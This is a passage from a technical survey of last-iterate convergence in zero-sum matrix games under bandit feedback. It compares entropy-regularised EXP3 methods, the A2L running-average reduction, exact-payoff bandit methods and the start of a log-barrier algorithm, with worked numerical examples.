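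Their algorithm takes δ as an input, so its guarantee does not by itself imply that the expected gap goes to zero. The algorithm in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* does not need δ. It is designed for games with several states, but it also covers matrix games, which have only one. By the conversion above, its high-probability guarantee also gives an expected gap of order t^(-1/4), without a seed.

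If both players see exactly the same loss, the shared coin tosses described earlier might replace the seed and bring the rate in expectation to t^(-1/3). The following is only a sketch:

1. In some exploration rounds, both players choose their actions uniformly at random and turn pairs of unequal losses into random digits.
2. The players use the digits from one stretch of rounds to choose the exploration rounds in the next, which is twice as long. They need only about log t digits, because a seed just has to pick out one round in every t^(1/3).
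3. If they have too few digits, both know it, and they play uniformly during the next stretch.

The third step does little harm. Let R be the difference between the largest and smallest entries of the matrix, and let the players have A and B actions. Two losses from uniform play differ with probability at least R/(AB), and any pair of strategies has a gap of at most R. If digits are scarce after t^(2/3) exploration rounds, R is probably at most about AB · t^(-2/3), up to logarithmic factors. For large t this is far below t^(-1/3), so even uniform play is close enough to equilibrium.

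Researchers have already removed the need for a shared random seed in a related problem. *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness* (Gan, 2026) studies cooperating players who choose among several channels. Players who choose the same channel receive nothing, and they see only their own rewards, so they cannot tell a collision from a bad channel. In 2020, Bubeck, Li, Peres and Sellke conjectured that without shared randomness or announced collisions, regret of order T^(2/3) was unavoidable even for two players. Gan disproved this with a strategy whose regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

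In Gan's strategy, all players know a fixed table whose rows are random-looking schedules. One player privately draws a row and tells the others its number by deliberately colliding with them or avoiding them, which takes only about log T bits. All players then use that row as their shared random schedule. The strategy works even if an adversary knows the table, as long as the adversary fixes all the rewards before the row is drawn.

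Players in a zero-sum game could try the same method, since each player's choices affect the other's losses. But a signal is clear only if the sender moves away from equilibrium, and the players do not initially know how strongly their actions affect each other's losses. Gan's players also share an objective, whereas in a zero-sum game, a player who learned the other's exploration schedule could profit by playing a best response in the exploration rounds.

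## Adding entropy to the game

Simultaneous Explore or Exploit confines the unstable play of EXP3-IX to rare rounds. Another approach changes the game slightly so that the players' strategies settle down by themselves. Each player acts as if it earned a small bonus for randomising, which gives the game a single equilibrium that both players approach. This point is only approximately an equilibrium of the original game.

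### What the penalty does

The entropy of a mixed strategy, H(x) = −(sum over a of x(a) ln x(a)), measures how random it is. It is zero for a single action and ln d for an even split between d actions. The regularised game replaces the expected loss with

xᵀGy − τH(x) + τH(y)

The min-player wants this number to be low and the max-player wants it to be high, so each benefits from higher entropy in its own strategy. At equilibrium, the min-player gives each action a positive probability proportional to exp(−(Gy)(a)/τ), where (Gy)(a) is the expected loss of action a against y.

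To see why the players now converge, write w for the pair (x, y) and F(w) for the pair (Gy, −Gᵀx), which lists the expected loss of every action for each player. A game is monotone if

⟨F(w) − F(w′), w − w′⟩ ≥ 0

for any two pairs w and w′. It is strongly monotone if the left side is at least a fixed multiple of the squared distance between them. In a matrix game the two players' contributions cancel, and the left side is exactly zero. Nothing pulls the players towards equilibrium, which is why exponential weights circles around it. The entropy penalty adds τ ln x(a) to the min-player's losses and τ ln y(b) to the max-player's, and the left side becomes

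τ (KL(w, w′) + KL(w′, w))

where KL adds up the divergences of the two players. By Pinsker's inequality, this is at least τ times the sum of the players' squared distances, so the regularised game is strongly monotone.

In the earlier example of matching pennies with η = 0.1, each circuit took the players about 37% farther from equilibrium. With a penalty of τ = 0.1, each circuit brings them about 27% closer. The penalty has to be strong enough for the step size. In this example, the players converge only if τ is above roughly η/2.

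The entropy bonus usually moves the equilibrium away from that of the original game. At the regularised equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating once the bonus is counted. Deviating changes the bonus of a player with d actions by at most τ ln d, so if the players have A and B actions, the duality gap in the original game is at most τ(ln A + ln B).

Suppose the max-player has one action and the min-player has two, with losses of 0.4 and 0.5. With τ = 0.1, the min-player uses the worse action 27% of the time, for a gap of 0.027. With τ = 0.05, it does so 12% of the time, for a gap of 0.012. With τ = 0.01, the gap is negligible. But the players do not know how much their actions differ, and for any τ there are games in which the gap is about 0.28τ.

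As with the quadratic penalty for noisy gradients, a smaller τ reduces this error but slows the players down.

### The 2023 algorithm

In 2023 Cai and colleagues used an entropy penalty to prove the first convergence rate for the strategies in play under bandit feedback. They start from EXP3-IX and use three quantities that shrink over time.

| Quantity | Formula | Value in round 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
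| Step size η | t^(-5/8) | 0.00018 |
| Bias γ in the loss estimates | t^(-3/8) | 0.0056 |
| Penalty τ | t^(-1/8) | 0.18 |

The min-player starts with the uniform strategy. In round t it does the following, and the max-player does the same with one minus the loss.

1. It draws an action from xₜ and sees the realised loss.
2. It estimates the loss of that action as the observed loss divided by xₜ(a) + γₜ, and the loss of every other action as zero.
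3. It adds τₜ ln xₜ(a) to the estimate for every action a.
4. It takes an exponential weights step of size ηₜ. The next strategy must give each of the d actions a probability of at least 1/(d(t + 1)²).

Step 2 biases the loss estimates using implicit exploration, as in EXP3-IX. In round one million, this lowers the average loss estimate for an action the player chooses with probability 1% by about 36%.

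Step 3 makes rare actions look better. In the same round it subtracts 0.82 from the estimate for a 1% action but only 0.002 from that for a 99% action. Together with step 4, and ignoring the minimum probability, this gives

xₜ₊₁(a) proportional to xₜ(a)^(1 − ηₜτₜ) · exp(−ηₜ · estimated loss of a)

An exponent below 1 flattens the strategy. It also makes the player gradually forget old losses, because each round reduces their influence by a fraction ητ = t^(-3/4). In round one million, the strategy depends mainly on roughly the last 32,000 rounds.

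The minimum probability in step 4 keeps the logarithm in step 3 from going to minus infinity as a probability approaches zero. With two actions and a million rounds, the logarithm stays above about −28. The minimum adds only about 1/t to the gap.

The players need no shared seed and do not have to know how long the game will last. Cai and colleagues proved that with probability at least 1 − O(δ), the gap in every round t is at most of order

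√d · ln^(3/2)(dt/δ) · t^(-1/8)

for d actions per player. They also prove a guarantee against an arbitrary opponent, with average regret of order t^(-1/8). That allows a total regret of about 178,000 over a million rounds, compared with 1,000 at the usual rate of √T.

### Where the exponent 1/8 comes from

The proof tracks the divergence D between the current regularised equilibrium and the players' strategies. In each round D shrinks by a fraction ητ, but new errors add to it. An error of size e per round therefore builds up to about e/(ητ). The table gives the accumulated errors, leaving out logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the number of actions.

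| Source of error | Accumulated size | With the chosen exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Finite steps along noisy estimates | η/τ | t^(-1/2) |
| Underestimated loss of the current strategy | γ/τ | t^(-1/4) |
| Random fluctuations in that estimate | √(η/τ) | t^(-1/4) |
| Overestimated loss of the equilibrium actions | η/γ | t^(-1/4) |
| Movement of the regularised equilibrium as τ falls | 1/(tητ) | t^(-1/4) |

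The bias γ appears on both sides of this balance, since a larger γ increases the underestimation error but reduces the overestimation error.

D is about t^(-1/4). By Pinsker's inequality, the distance between the strategies in play and the regularised equilibrium is at most about √D, which is about t^(-1/8). The penalty adds an error of order τ, which is also t^(-1/8).

No other powers of t would give a better rate with this proof. Suppose τ = t^(-a). Then D must be at most t^(-2a) for the distance to be no larger than the error from the penalty.

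1. The underestimation error γ/τ is small enough only if γ is at most t^(-3a).
2. The overestimation error η/γ then requires η to be at most t^(-5a).
3. The regularised equilibrium moves by about 1/t per round. To keep up with it, the players need η to be at least t^(-(1 − 3a)).
4. The last two conditions are compatible only if 5a ≤ 1 − 3a, so a is at most 1/8.

The bound is very weak for games of realistic length. With two actions per player and δ = 0.05, it would stay above 1 for about 10²² rounds even if the unstated constant were 1. The proof's argument applies only after about 19 billion rounds, and the constant covers the earlier rounds. The algorithm may approach equilibrium sooner than the bound guarantees.

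### A faster rate in expectation

In an appendix, Cai and colleagues drop the bias γ and bound the expected gap instead. The loss estimates are then unbiased, and the errors from underestimation, overestimation and random fluctuations average to zero, leaving only the errors η/τ and 1/(tητ).

With τ = t^(-a) and D at most t^(-2a), the first of these requires η to be at most t^(-3a), and the second again requires η to be at least t^(-(1 − 3a)). Both can now hold for a as large as 1/6, where η = t^(-1/2). At that value, the expected divergence is about t^(-1/3) and the expected gap is about t^(-1/6).

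The expected divergence bounds the mean squared distance, so the proof also gives an L² rate of t^(-1/6), which is the rate Fiegel and colleagues list in their 2025 paper. The best possible L² rate is t^(-1/4).

### Monotone games with many players

*Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback* (Dong, Wang and Yu, 2024) extends regularised learning to monotone games with any number of players, each of whom chooses a point in a convex set. Examples include firms deciding how much to produce and players dividing traffic between routes. A zero-sum matrix game also belongs to this class if each player's chosen point is its mixed strategy.

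Each of their players shifts its strategy slightly in a random direction, sees the resulting loss, and multiplies the direction by that loss. On average this gives an estimate of the slope of the loss, rather than a separate estimate of each action's loss. The main theorems assume that players see the exact loss of the strategies they chose, which in a matrix game would be the expected loss xᵀGy. An appendix allows for zero-mean noise.

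Papers differ on the rate this implies for matrix games. Fiegel and colleagues list a duality gap of T^(-1/8) with high probability, while Dong and colleagues list T^(-1/6) in expectation. The theorems support the second figure, with some caveats.

The main rate, T^(-1/4) in expectation, bounds a Bregman divergence built from a convex function p. The theorem requires every cost function to stay convex after one subtracts a positive multiple of p. In a matrix game, each player's cost is linear in its own strategy, so p must also be linear. But the Bregman divergence of a linear function is zero between any two points, so the bound then holds for any strategies. In the 2025 version of the paper, Dong and colleagues warn that the measure can be vacuous for linear p. They add that neither this divergence nor the duality gap bounds the other in general.

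Fiegel and colleagues treated T^(-1/4) as a rate for the Kullback-Leibler divergence and took its square root to get T^(-1/8). The theorem does not support this for matrix games. The only high-probability theorem in the paper's main text also excludes matrix games, because it applies to strongly monotone games.

A separate theorem covers linear costs. The players add a penalty with τ = T^(-1/6), and the error after T rounds is about T^(-1/6) in expectation. They have to know T in advance. The theorem also measures the error against equilibrium strategies x* and y* instead of best responses, which in a two-player zero-sum game gives

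xᵀGy* − x*ᵀGy

In matching pennies this quantity is always zero, because every strategy breaks even against an even split. The theorem as stated does not bound the duality gap. However, its proof shows convergence to the equilibrium of the regularised game, and a bound on the distance to that equilibrium would also bound the gap.

Dong and colleagues also ran their algorithm on a matrix game with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), where it performed about as well as methods that use exact gradients. But the min-player always does better with the first row and the max-player with the second column, so this game does not test convergence to a mixed equilibrium. An appendix reports results for other matrices.

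### Uncoupled Regularized EXP3

In 2025 Fiegel and colleagues reached the exponent 1/4 with a simpler algorithm, Uncoupled Regularized EXP3. It uses unbiased loss estimates and sets no minimum probability. It keeps τ fixed, so the regularised equilibrium does not move, and uses the step size ηₜ = 2/(τ(t + 1)).

Each player stores an intermediate strategy x̃, which starts uniform. In round t, the player makes a two-part update, with one part before playing and one after.

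1. Before playing, it flattens x̃ₜ. The strategy xₜ minimises (1 − ηₜτ) KL(x, x̃ₜ) + ηₜτ KL(x, u), where u is the uniform strategy. This makes xₜ(a) proportional to x̃ₜ(a)^(1 − ηₜτ).
2. It draws an action from xₜ and computes the plain importance-weighted estimate of every action's loss.
3. It takes an exponential weights step of size ηₜ from xₜ to get x̃ₜ₊₁.

The exponent in the first step is (t − 1)/(t + 1). In round 9 it is 0.8, which turns a split of 99% to 1% into about 97.5% to 2.5%. The flattening weakens as the game goes on.

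Multiplying out the updates gives a simple formula for the intermediate strategy:

x̃ₜ₊₁(a) proportional to exp(−ℓ̄ₜ(a)/τ)

Here ℓ̄ₜ(a) is a weighted average of all the loss estimates for action a so far, with round s weighted in proportion to s. The player therefore plays a softened best response to its estimate of the opponent's past behaviour, and never has to average strategies.

Write x^τ and y^τ for the regularised equilibrium. Fiegel and colleagues proved that for τ up to 1,

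E[KL(x^τ, x̃ₜ) + KL(y^τ, ỹₜ)] ≤ 2(A + B)/(τ²t)

The proof is short. Let Dₜ be the expected divergence on the left.

1. The penalty shrinks the divergence by a fraction ηₜτ in each round. The errors in the loss estimates average to zero.
2. Noise adds at most ηₜ²(A + B)/2. As in Exp3, the proof weights each squared estimate by the probability of the action, which cancels the large values for rare actions.
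3. Let C = 2(A + B)/τ². With the chosen step size, the noise term equals C/(t + 1)². If Dₜ is at most C/t, then Dₜ₊₁ is at most C(t − 1)/(t(t + 1)) + C/(t + 1)², which is less than C/(t + 1).

Pinsker's inequality implies that the players are within about 1/(τ√T) of the regularised equilibrium after T rounds. The penalty adds an error of about τ. Choosing τ of order T^(-1/4) balances the two, so the gap is also of order T^(-1/4).

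Fiegel and colleagues compare their bound on the divergence with the slower rate of 1/(τ√t) from Dong and colleagues. At that slower rate, the players would be within 1/√(τ√T) of the regularised equilibrium. Balancing this distance against τ gives a rate of T^(-1/6), with the same exponent as in the theorem for linear costs.

### The bound for a million rounds

With the constants included, Fiegel and colleagues set

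τ = ((A + B)/T)^(1/4) · √(2/(ln A + ln B))

and prove that the L² size of the gap in round T is at most

3√2 · ((A + B)/T)^(1/4) · √(ln(AB))

When each player has two actions and T = 1,000,000, τ is about 0.054 and the bound is about 0.22. The penalty and the remaining distance to the regularised equilibrium each contribute at most 0.075. Adding these two errors would give a bound of about 0.15, but the published proof combines them more loosely.

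A bound of 0.22 on the root mean square gap is still weak for a single run. By Markov's inequality, it implies only that the gap is at most 1.0 with probability 95%, and the gap can never exceed 1 when losses lie between 0 and 1. With ten actions per player, the bound rises to 0.61. For d actions per player, it grows as d^(1/4), up to a logarithmic factor, much more slowly than the d² in the later log-barrier result.

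### Why the horizon matters

The players must choose τ before they start, and the choice is right only for rounds near T. For earlier rounds, Fiegel and colleagues give a guarantee of order min(1, T^(1/4)/√t). The table compares this guarantee with a true t^(-1/4) rate when the players choose τ for a million rounds. It leaves out constants and logarithms, and the last row assumes that the players keep using the same τ.

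| Round | τ chosen for T = 1,000,000 | Rate t^(-1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.056 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.010 |

In the early rounds, τ is too small, so the players approach the regularised equilibrium slowly. After a million rounds, it is too large, and more play cannot remove the error it causes.

Players who know T could get a smaller gap in the final round by switching to their EXP3-IX averages, as described earlier. But Uncoupled Regularized EXP3's guarantee improves steadily before round T, and the algorithm doesn't need to average strategies.

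### Why the penalty cannot simply shrink

Fiegel and colleagues tried to remedy this by letting τ fall as t^(-1/4) during the game, but could not prove that the method converges. They explain that the regularised equilibrium sometimes approaches the true one too slowly when an equilibrium strategy gives some action probability zero.

In the earlier example with one opponent action, suppose the losses of the min-player's two actions differ by 0.01. At round 100 million, τ is also 0.01, and the regularised equilibrium still uses the worse action 27% of the time, although the true equilibrium never uses it. By round 200 million this falls to about 23%.

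The player tracks this moving target with ητ of about 2/t, so old losses lose their influence only over a period comparable to the whole game so far. By a rough calculation, the player stays about 2 percentage points behind even without noise. This lag does not shrink with time, since if the actions differed by 0.001, it would be just as large around round one trillion, when τ reaches 0.001. The distance to the regularised equilibrium therefore cannot be proved to fall as t^(-1/4) in every game.

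The lag hardly affects the gap, though. Using an action that is worse by 0.01 an extra 2% of the time raises the expected loss by only 0.0002. The problem is therefore with measuring progress by distance to the regularised equilibrium, and the example gives no reason to think that the algorithm itself fails. Fiegel and colleagues (2026) track the size of the regularised losses instead of this distance.

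Cai and colleagues avoid the lag by making ητ much larger than 1/t. Their players forget faster and keep up with the moving equilibrium, but they average over fewer rounds, so noise affects them more. This is partly why their exponents are 1/8 and 1/6 instead of 1/4.

### Switching between two copies

Fiegel and colleagues instead obtain an anytime guarantee by running the algorithm repeatedly with longer horizons. Run i lasts 32 · i · 2^i rounds, slightly more than twice as long as the one before, and uses a smaller τ. They keep the old copy of the algorithm running and switch to the new one gradually to avoid the large gaps that follow a simple restart.

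In round j of run i, which has length Tᵢ, the players use the new copy with probability

min(1, exp(j/Sᵢ)/Tᵢ), with Sᵢ = 8 · 2^i

and the old copy otherwise. Only the copy they use learns from that round. They must both use the same copy, and they coordinate through a shared seed, as in Simultaneous Explore or Exploit.

The probability of using the new copy grows exponentially because the more the players have used it, the more often they can use it. After s rounds of use, the new copy has a mean squared gap of about √Tᵢ/s. For it to add no more than about 1/√Tᵢ to the overall mean squared gap, the players should use it with probability at most s/Tᵢ. At this limit, s grows at a rate proportional to s, but the switch would still take longer than the run. Fiegel and colleagues therefore let the probability grow 4i times faster, which increases the final bound by a factor of about √(ln t).

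By the start of run 10, for example, the players have played 262,208 rounds, and the run lasts another 327,680. They start by using the new copy with probability 1 in 327,680. About 52,000 rounds into the run, the probability is 1 in 570 and they have used the new copy about 14 times. After about 104,000 rounds, they have used it about 8,000 times and start using it every round.

The resulting L² bound holds in every round:

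30 · ((A + B)/t)^(1/4) · √(ln(AB) · ln t)

This bound matches the lower bound for p = 2 up to constants and logarithms. With two actions per player, it is about 5.9 after a million rounds and falls below 1 only after about three billion. Fiegel and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme shares some weaknesses of Simultaneous Explore or Exploit, since the players use the old copy only to keep the anytime guarantee.

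### Why entropy gives a bound only on average

The L² guarantee does not extend directly to high probability, because the proof controls the noise only on average. When the min-player draws action a, which has probability x(a), the noise term contains x(a) times the squared estimate, which equals the squared loss divided by x(a). If the action had a 1% probability and the loss is 1, this quantity is 100. Its average over the player's possible draws is at most the number of actions, here two, but a high-probability proof must handle the values that actually occur.

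Cai and colleagues solved this problem with the bias γ, which limits the same quantity to 1/γ in every round but slows convergence. In 2026, Fiegel and colleagues avoided the bias by replacing entropy with a log-barrier penalty. The factor x(a) then becomes x(a)², which cancels the division and leaves only the squared loss, which is at most 1.

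## Playing the running average

An entropy penalty changes the game to make the strategies in play converge. In 2025, Cai and colleagues kept the original game and used the fact that average strategies already approach equilibrium. Each player runs an ordinary learning algorithm in private, but plays the average of all the strategies the algorithm has produced so far. The players therefore see losses against each other's averages, while their algorithms require losses against each other's latest private strategies. If payoffs are linear, as in a matrix game, each player can calculate the required losses exactly from the ones it sees.

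### Recovering the learner's losses

Let uₛ and vₛ be the strategies that the min-player's and max-player's private learners produce in round s. In round t the players use the averages

xₜ = (u₁ + … + uₜ)/t and yₜ = (v₁ + … + vₜ)/t

Under gradient feedback, the min-player sees Gyₜ, the loss of each of its actions against the max-player's average. Its learner needs gₜ = Gvₜ, the losses against the strategy that the other learner has just produced. The min-player therefore computes

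gₜ = t · Gyₜ − (g₁ + … + gₜ₋₁)

and passes the result to its learner. The max-player does the same with its gains. Cai and colleagues call this reduction A2L, for "average to last", and prove by induction that it recovers the right losses:

1. In round 1 each average consists of a single strategy, so Gy₁ = Gv₁.
2. Suppose the players have recovered the right losses in every round before t. Their learners have then received exactly the losses they would have received if the players had used their strategies directly, so they produce the same uₜ and vₜ as in that case.
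3. Because the loss is linear in the max-player's strategy, t · Gyₜ equals Gv₁ + … + Gvₜ. Subtracting the earlier losses leaves Gvₜ.

Suppose the learners follow the four-round cycle in matching pennies. The max-player's learner then chooses heads, tails and tails in the first three rounds.

| Round | Max-player's chance of showing heads | Loss of heads that the min-player sees | Recovered loss of heads |
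|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 × (−1) = −1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 × 0 − (−1) = 1 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3 × 1/3 − (−1 + 1) = 1 |

The recovered losses are correct, because heads wins a coin against heads and loses one against tails. The learners' own strategies still have a gap of 2 in every round, but the strategies actually played have gaps of 2, 1, 2/3 and 0 in the first four rounds and 2/5, 1/3, 2/7 and 0 in the next four.

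Whatever learners the players use, the gap in round t is the learners' combined regret divided by t. The players can therefore use any learners with low regret, even exponential weights, which on its own spirals away from equilibrium. With optimistic multiplicative weights, the gap shrinks at the 1/t rate under gradient feedback.

Playing a learner's running average is an older idea in optimisation. Orabona traces it to a 2015 method by Nesterov and Shikhman, which Cutkosky independently rediscovered and generalised in *Anytime Online-to-Batch Conversions, Optimism, and Acceleration* (2019). Cutkosky's learner receives the gradient at the average point without correction, which works for a single learner minimising a fixed function. In a game, the players' total losses cancel only if each learner's losses are computed against the other learner's strategies rather than their average. In round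 2 of the example, the uncorrected losses would be zero for both heads and tails, although the other learner had chosen tails.

The reduction fails if a player's loss is not linear in the opponent's strategy. For example, if the loss is the square of a number the opponent chooses, choices of 0 and 1 give an average loss of 1/2, but the average choice, 1/2, gives a loss of 1/4. The reduction works in games where players on a network each play a matrix game against their neighbours.

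The method also relies on the opponent playing a running average. If the max-player instead shows heads in round 99 and tails in round 100, the recovered loss of heads in round 100 is 100 × 1 − 99 × (−1) = 199, although no real loss exceeds 1. An opponent with a fixed strategy causes no such problem, because the recovered losses are the same in every round. For gradient feedback, Cai and colleagues suggest that a player monitor its own regret and switch to an ordinary no-regret algorithm if the regret grows faster than log T. Regret cannot grow that fast when everyone uses their method.

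### Estimating the losses in epochs

Under bandit feedback, the players cannot see the vector Gyₜ and have to estimate it. The formula for gₜ multiplies any error in this estimate by t. If the players could recover the learners' losses without error, they could match the t^(-1/2) rate of average strategies.

Cai and colleagues' algorithm, A2L-OMWU-Bandit, controls this error by dividing play into epochs. Epoch t lasts d ln(1/δ) · t⁴ rounds, where d is the larger of the two players' action counts. The min-player does the following in epoch t, and the max-player does the same with its gains.

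1. It computes the average xₜ of its learner's strategies so far, one per epoch. It mixes this average with the uniform strategy, giving the uniform strategy weight 1/t, and plays the mixture throughout the epoch.
2. For each action, it averages the losses it saw when it played that action. Call the resulting vector Lₜ.
3. It computes t · Lₜ − (t − 1) · Lₜ₋₁ as an estimate of the learner's losses.
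4. It passes this estimate to its learner, optimistic multiplicative weights with step size 1/12.

The players don't need a seed, but their epochs must start and end together. They therefore need to start at the same time and agree on d and δ, so each has to know something about how many actions the other has.

With two actions per player and δ = 0.05, the players are in epoch 15 after a million rounds, and their learners have updated only 14 times. Epoch 15 lasts about 303,000 rounds. Each player gives each action a probability of at least 1/30, so it should play each one at least about 10,000 times during the epoch. If losses are 0 or 1, the average loss for an action then has a standard error of up to 0.005. Multiplying by 15 raises this limit to 0.075.

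In general, a rare action gets about t³ plays in epoch t, so the error in Lₜ is about t^(-3/2). Multiplying this error by t gives about t^(-1/2).

### Why the errors mostly cancel

The final rate depends on how much these errors add to the learners' regret. The simplest way to bound this is to add up the errors' sizes. If Δₜ is the error in Lₜ, the extra regret after T epochs is at most about the sum of t|Δₜ|. With errors of t^(-3/2), this sum is about √T, so the gap in epoch T is about T^(-1/2). T epochs take about T⁵ rounds, so the rate after k rounds would be only k^(-1/10).

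Longer epochs would help. Cai and colleagues report that this first-order analysis gives k^(-1/7) with the best choice of parameters, but their bound on the estimation error seems to give a slightly better rate, k^(-1/6). For the sum to grow only logarithmically, the errors must be about t^(-2), and epochs of t⁵ rounds achieve this because a rare action then gets t⁴ plays. The exponent 1/7 would follow from a cruder error bound that requires epochs of t⁶ rounds.

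The actual proof uses the fact that each error enters twice with opposite signs. If L₁₅ is too high by 0.005 for some action, the learner's estimated loss for that action is too high by 0.075 in epoch 15 and too low by 0.075 in epoch 16. If the learner used the same strategy in both epochs, the two errors would have no net effect on its regret. Only the change in strategy matters:

1. Rearranging the sum leaves terms of size at most t|Δₜ| · mₜ, where mₜ is how far the learner's strategy moves between epochs t and t + 1. There is also a final term of about T|Δ_T|, which is small.
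2. The regret bound for optimistic multiplicative weights contains a negative term for movement. Part of it, mₜ²/(8η), is available to offset these errors.
3. For any mₜ, the difference t|Δₜ| · mₜ − mₜ²/(8η) is at most 2η(tΔₜ)².
4. With errors of t^(-3/2), the square (tΔₜ)² is about 1/t, so the sum over T epochs is only about ln T.

The learners' averages therefore have a gap of about 1/t in epoch t, and mixing with the uniform strategy adds about 1/t more. After t epochs the players have played about d t⁵ rounds, ignoring logarithms, so the gap after k rounds is about (d/k)^(1/5). With high probability, this bound holds in all rounds at once. Mixing in less of the uniform strategy would not improve the exponent, because players would try rare actions less often and the epochs would have to be longer.

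The published proof omits a small bias that does not change the exponent. It assumes Lₜ is an unbiased estimate of the losses against the opponent's average, but the opponent also mixes in the uniform strategy. The uniform strategy has weight 1/t, so multiplying by t gives it the same total weight in every epoch, and the subtraction in step 3 of the algorithm removes it. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the remaining bias is at most 1/t per epoch, which adds only about log T to the regret.

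Cai and colleagues also tried the same estimation procedure with accelerated optimistic gradient, which reaches 1/t under gradient feedback without this reduction, but they could not prove a rate faster than t^(-1/8). That algorithm's convergence proof requires a measure of progress to improve almost every time the players update, so an error in one update affects the analysis of later ones. By contrast, a regret bound only requires the total effect of the errors to be small.

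The constants are large. With two actions per player and δ = 0.05, the explicit bound in the proof falls below 1 only after about 7 × 10²⁰ rounds. Much of this comes from a term that grows as the square of log t, with a coefficient above 100.

### Exact payoffs of mixed strategies

Maiti and colleagues use the same reduction in games where the players choose points x and y, each from a compact convex set, and the loss is xᵀGy. They give pricing, resource allocation and routing as applications. Their players approach equilibrium at a rate of k^(-1/4) with high probability, which improves on Dong and colleagues' rate of k^(-1/6) in expectation.

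A matrix game has this form if the chosen points are mixed strategies. But the players then see xᵀGy, the exact expected loss for their mixed strategies, instead of the loss from one random draw of actions. Maiti and colleagues call seeing the expected loss standard bandit feedback, and describe the usual matrix-game version, with drawn actions, as a variant.

The exact number makes very small experiments informative. Epoch t lasts about t³ rounds. In each round, the player tosses a coin to decide whether to play its running average or shift a fraction λ = 1/t² of its weight towards a test point. It chooses the test point at random from a fixed list that covers the directions in its set. It then pairs rounds of the two kinds. If the losses are r without the shift and r′ with it, the estimated loss at the test point is

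(r′ − (1 − λ) r)/λ

Suppose in epoch 10 of matching pennies, the min-player's average strategy plays heads 60% of the time and the max-player's plays heads 45% of the time. The expected loss is 0.02. If the min-player shifts 1% of its weight to heads, it plays heads with probability 60.4% and the loss becomes 0.0208. The formula gives (0.0208 − 0.99 × 0.02)/0.01 = 0.1, which is exactly the loss of heads against a max-player who plays heads 45% of the time.

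The max-player's own shifts add noise but are equally small. In this example, they give the estimate from one pair of rounds a standard deviation of about 0.2. If the players instead saw a random draw of −1 or +1, the same formula would have a standard deviation of about 141, and a player would need nearly half a million times as many pairs for the same accuracy.

The noise in the exact version shrinks in proportion to λ, which cancels the division by λ, so exploring very little doesn't make the players' estimates worse. The players combine the estimates from all pairs by least squares, and their learners use a quadratic penalty fitted to the shape of each player's set.

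| | A2L-OMWU-Bandit | Maiti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the players see | Loss from one draw of actions | Exact expected loss |
| Length of epoch t | d t⁴ | t³ |
| Weight moved to explore | 1/t | 1/t² |
| Error in the estimated losses | t^(-3/2) | t^(-3/2) |
| Gap in epoch t | 1/t | 1/t |
| Rate after k rounds | k^(-1/5) | k^(-1/4) |

The table leaves out logarithms, and it leaves out the dependence on the number of actions or dimensions except in the epoch length. The bound by Maiti and colleagues grows as the cube of the dimension, but their epoch length does not depend on it, so neither player needs to know the dimension of the other's set.

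Maiti and colleagues call the two kinds of feedback "fundamentally different" and the results "not directly comparable". Fiegel and colleagues draw the same distinction between their setting and earlier work on monotone games. The rate k^(-1/4) matches the high-probability limit for matrix games under bandit feedback, but that limit depends on random losses of 0 or 1 and does not apply here.

Exact payoffs may allow much faster convergence. Suppose the players in a matrix game take turns exploring on a shared timetable. While the max-player holds its average fixed, the min-player shifts a little weight to each of its actions in turn, and then they swap roles. With no noise, the formula above gives every loss exactly. If the players have A and B actions, they need A + B + 1 rounds to learn what gradient feedback would give them in one. Since A2L has a rate of 1/t under gradient feedback, this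 would give a rate of about (A + B)/k, ignoring logarithms. The sketch requires each player to know how many actions the other has, which Maiti and colleagues do not allow. They leave open the best possible rate for their setting.

### Whether averaging defeats the purpose

Researchers studied last-iterate convergence partly to avoid computing averages, but A2L computes one in every round, which Cai and colleagues list as a limitation. *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025) argues that in large games, calculating an average strategy takes considerable computing power and approximating it introduces further errors. It adds that averages include poor early strategies, which can slow convergence. This happens in A2L-OMWU-Bandit, where the uniform starting strategy still makes up 1/15 of the average in epoch 15.

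How much the objection matters depends on why one wants last-iterate convergence. If the aim is for players to be hard to exploit while they learn, A2L achieves it, because players draw their actions from the averaged strategies. Averaging also takes little computation in a matrix game, since each player updates a list of d probabilities only once per epoch.

Hait and colleagues also note that averaging could be cumbersome for neural networks. The player could instead store past networks and pick one at random, which would take little storage here because the learner produces only one strategy per epoch. In the example with two actions, the player would need 15 networks after a million rounds and about 240 after a trillion.

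But even without the average, the algorithm would not suit games large enough to need a network. In every epoch, it plays each action many times to estimate that action's loss separately, so the epochs get longer as the number of actions grows.

Zhang later built on the reduction in the setting where players see each other's actions. When actions are hidden, k^(-1/5) was the best known high-probability rate for matrix games until 2026, when Fiegel and colleagues improved on it with a log-barrier algorithm that does not average strategies.

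## The log-barrier algorithm

In April 2026, Fiegel and colleagues gave the first algorithm that, with high probability, keeps the gap near t^(-1/4) in all rounds at once when players see only their own losses and have neither a shared seed nor a known horizon. No uniform guarantee can have a better exponent. Their two methods from 2025 gave weaker t^(-1/4) guarantees, since one needs a shared seed and the other works best near a horizon chosen in advance. In February 2026, Maiti and colleagues obtained t^(-1/4) with high probability, but for players who see the exact expected loss of their mixed strategies.

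The new algorithm closely resembles the 2023 algorithm by Cai and colleagues. In both, each player runs mirror descent on importance-weighted loss estimates, with a penalty that weakens over time. Hait and colleagues describe the form of the penalty as the difference between the two. The new algorithm also omits the bias in the loss estimates and the minimum probability for each action.

### The penalty and the update

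The log-barrier of a mixed strategy x is

Ψ(x) = −(sum over a of ln x(a))

The log barrier Ψ goes to infinity as any probability approaches zero, so it keeps every action in use. Researchers had used it in single-player algorithms since at least 2016. In the regularised game, the min-player incurs a penalty of τΨ(x) on top of its expected loss, and the max-player incurs a penalty of τΨ(y).

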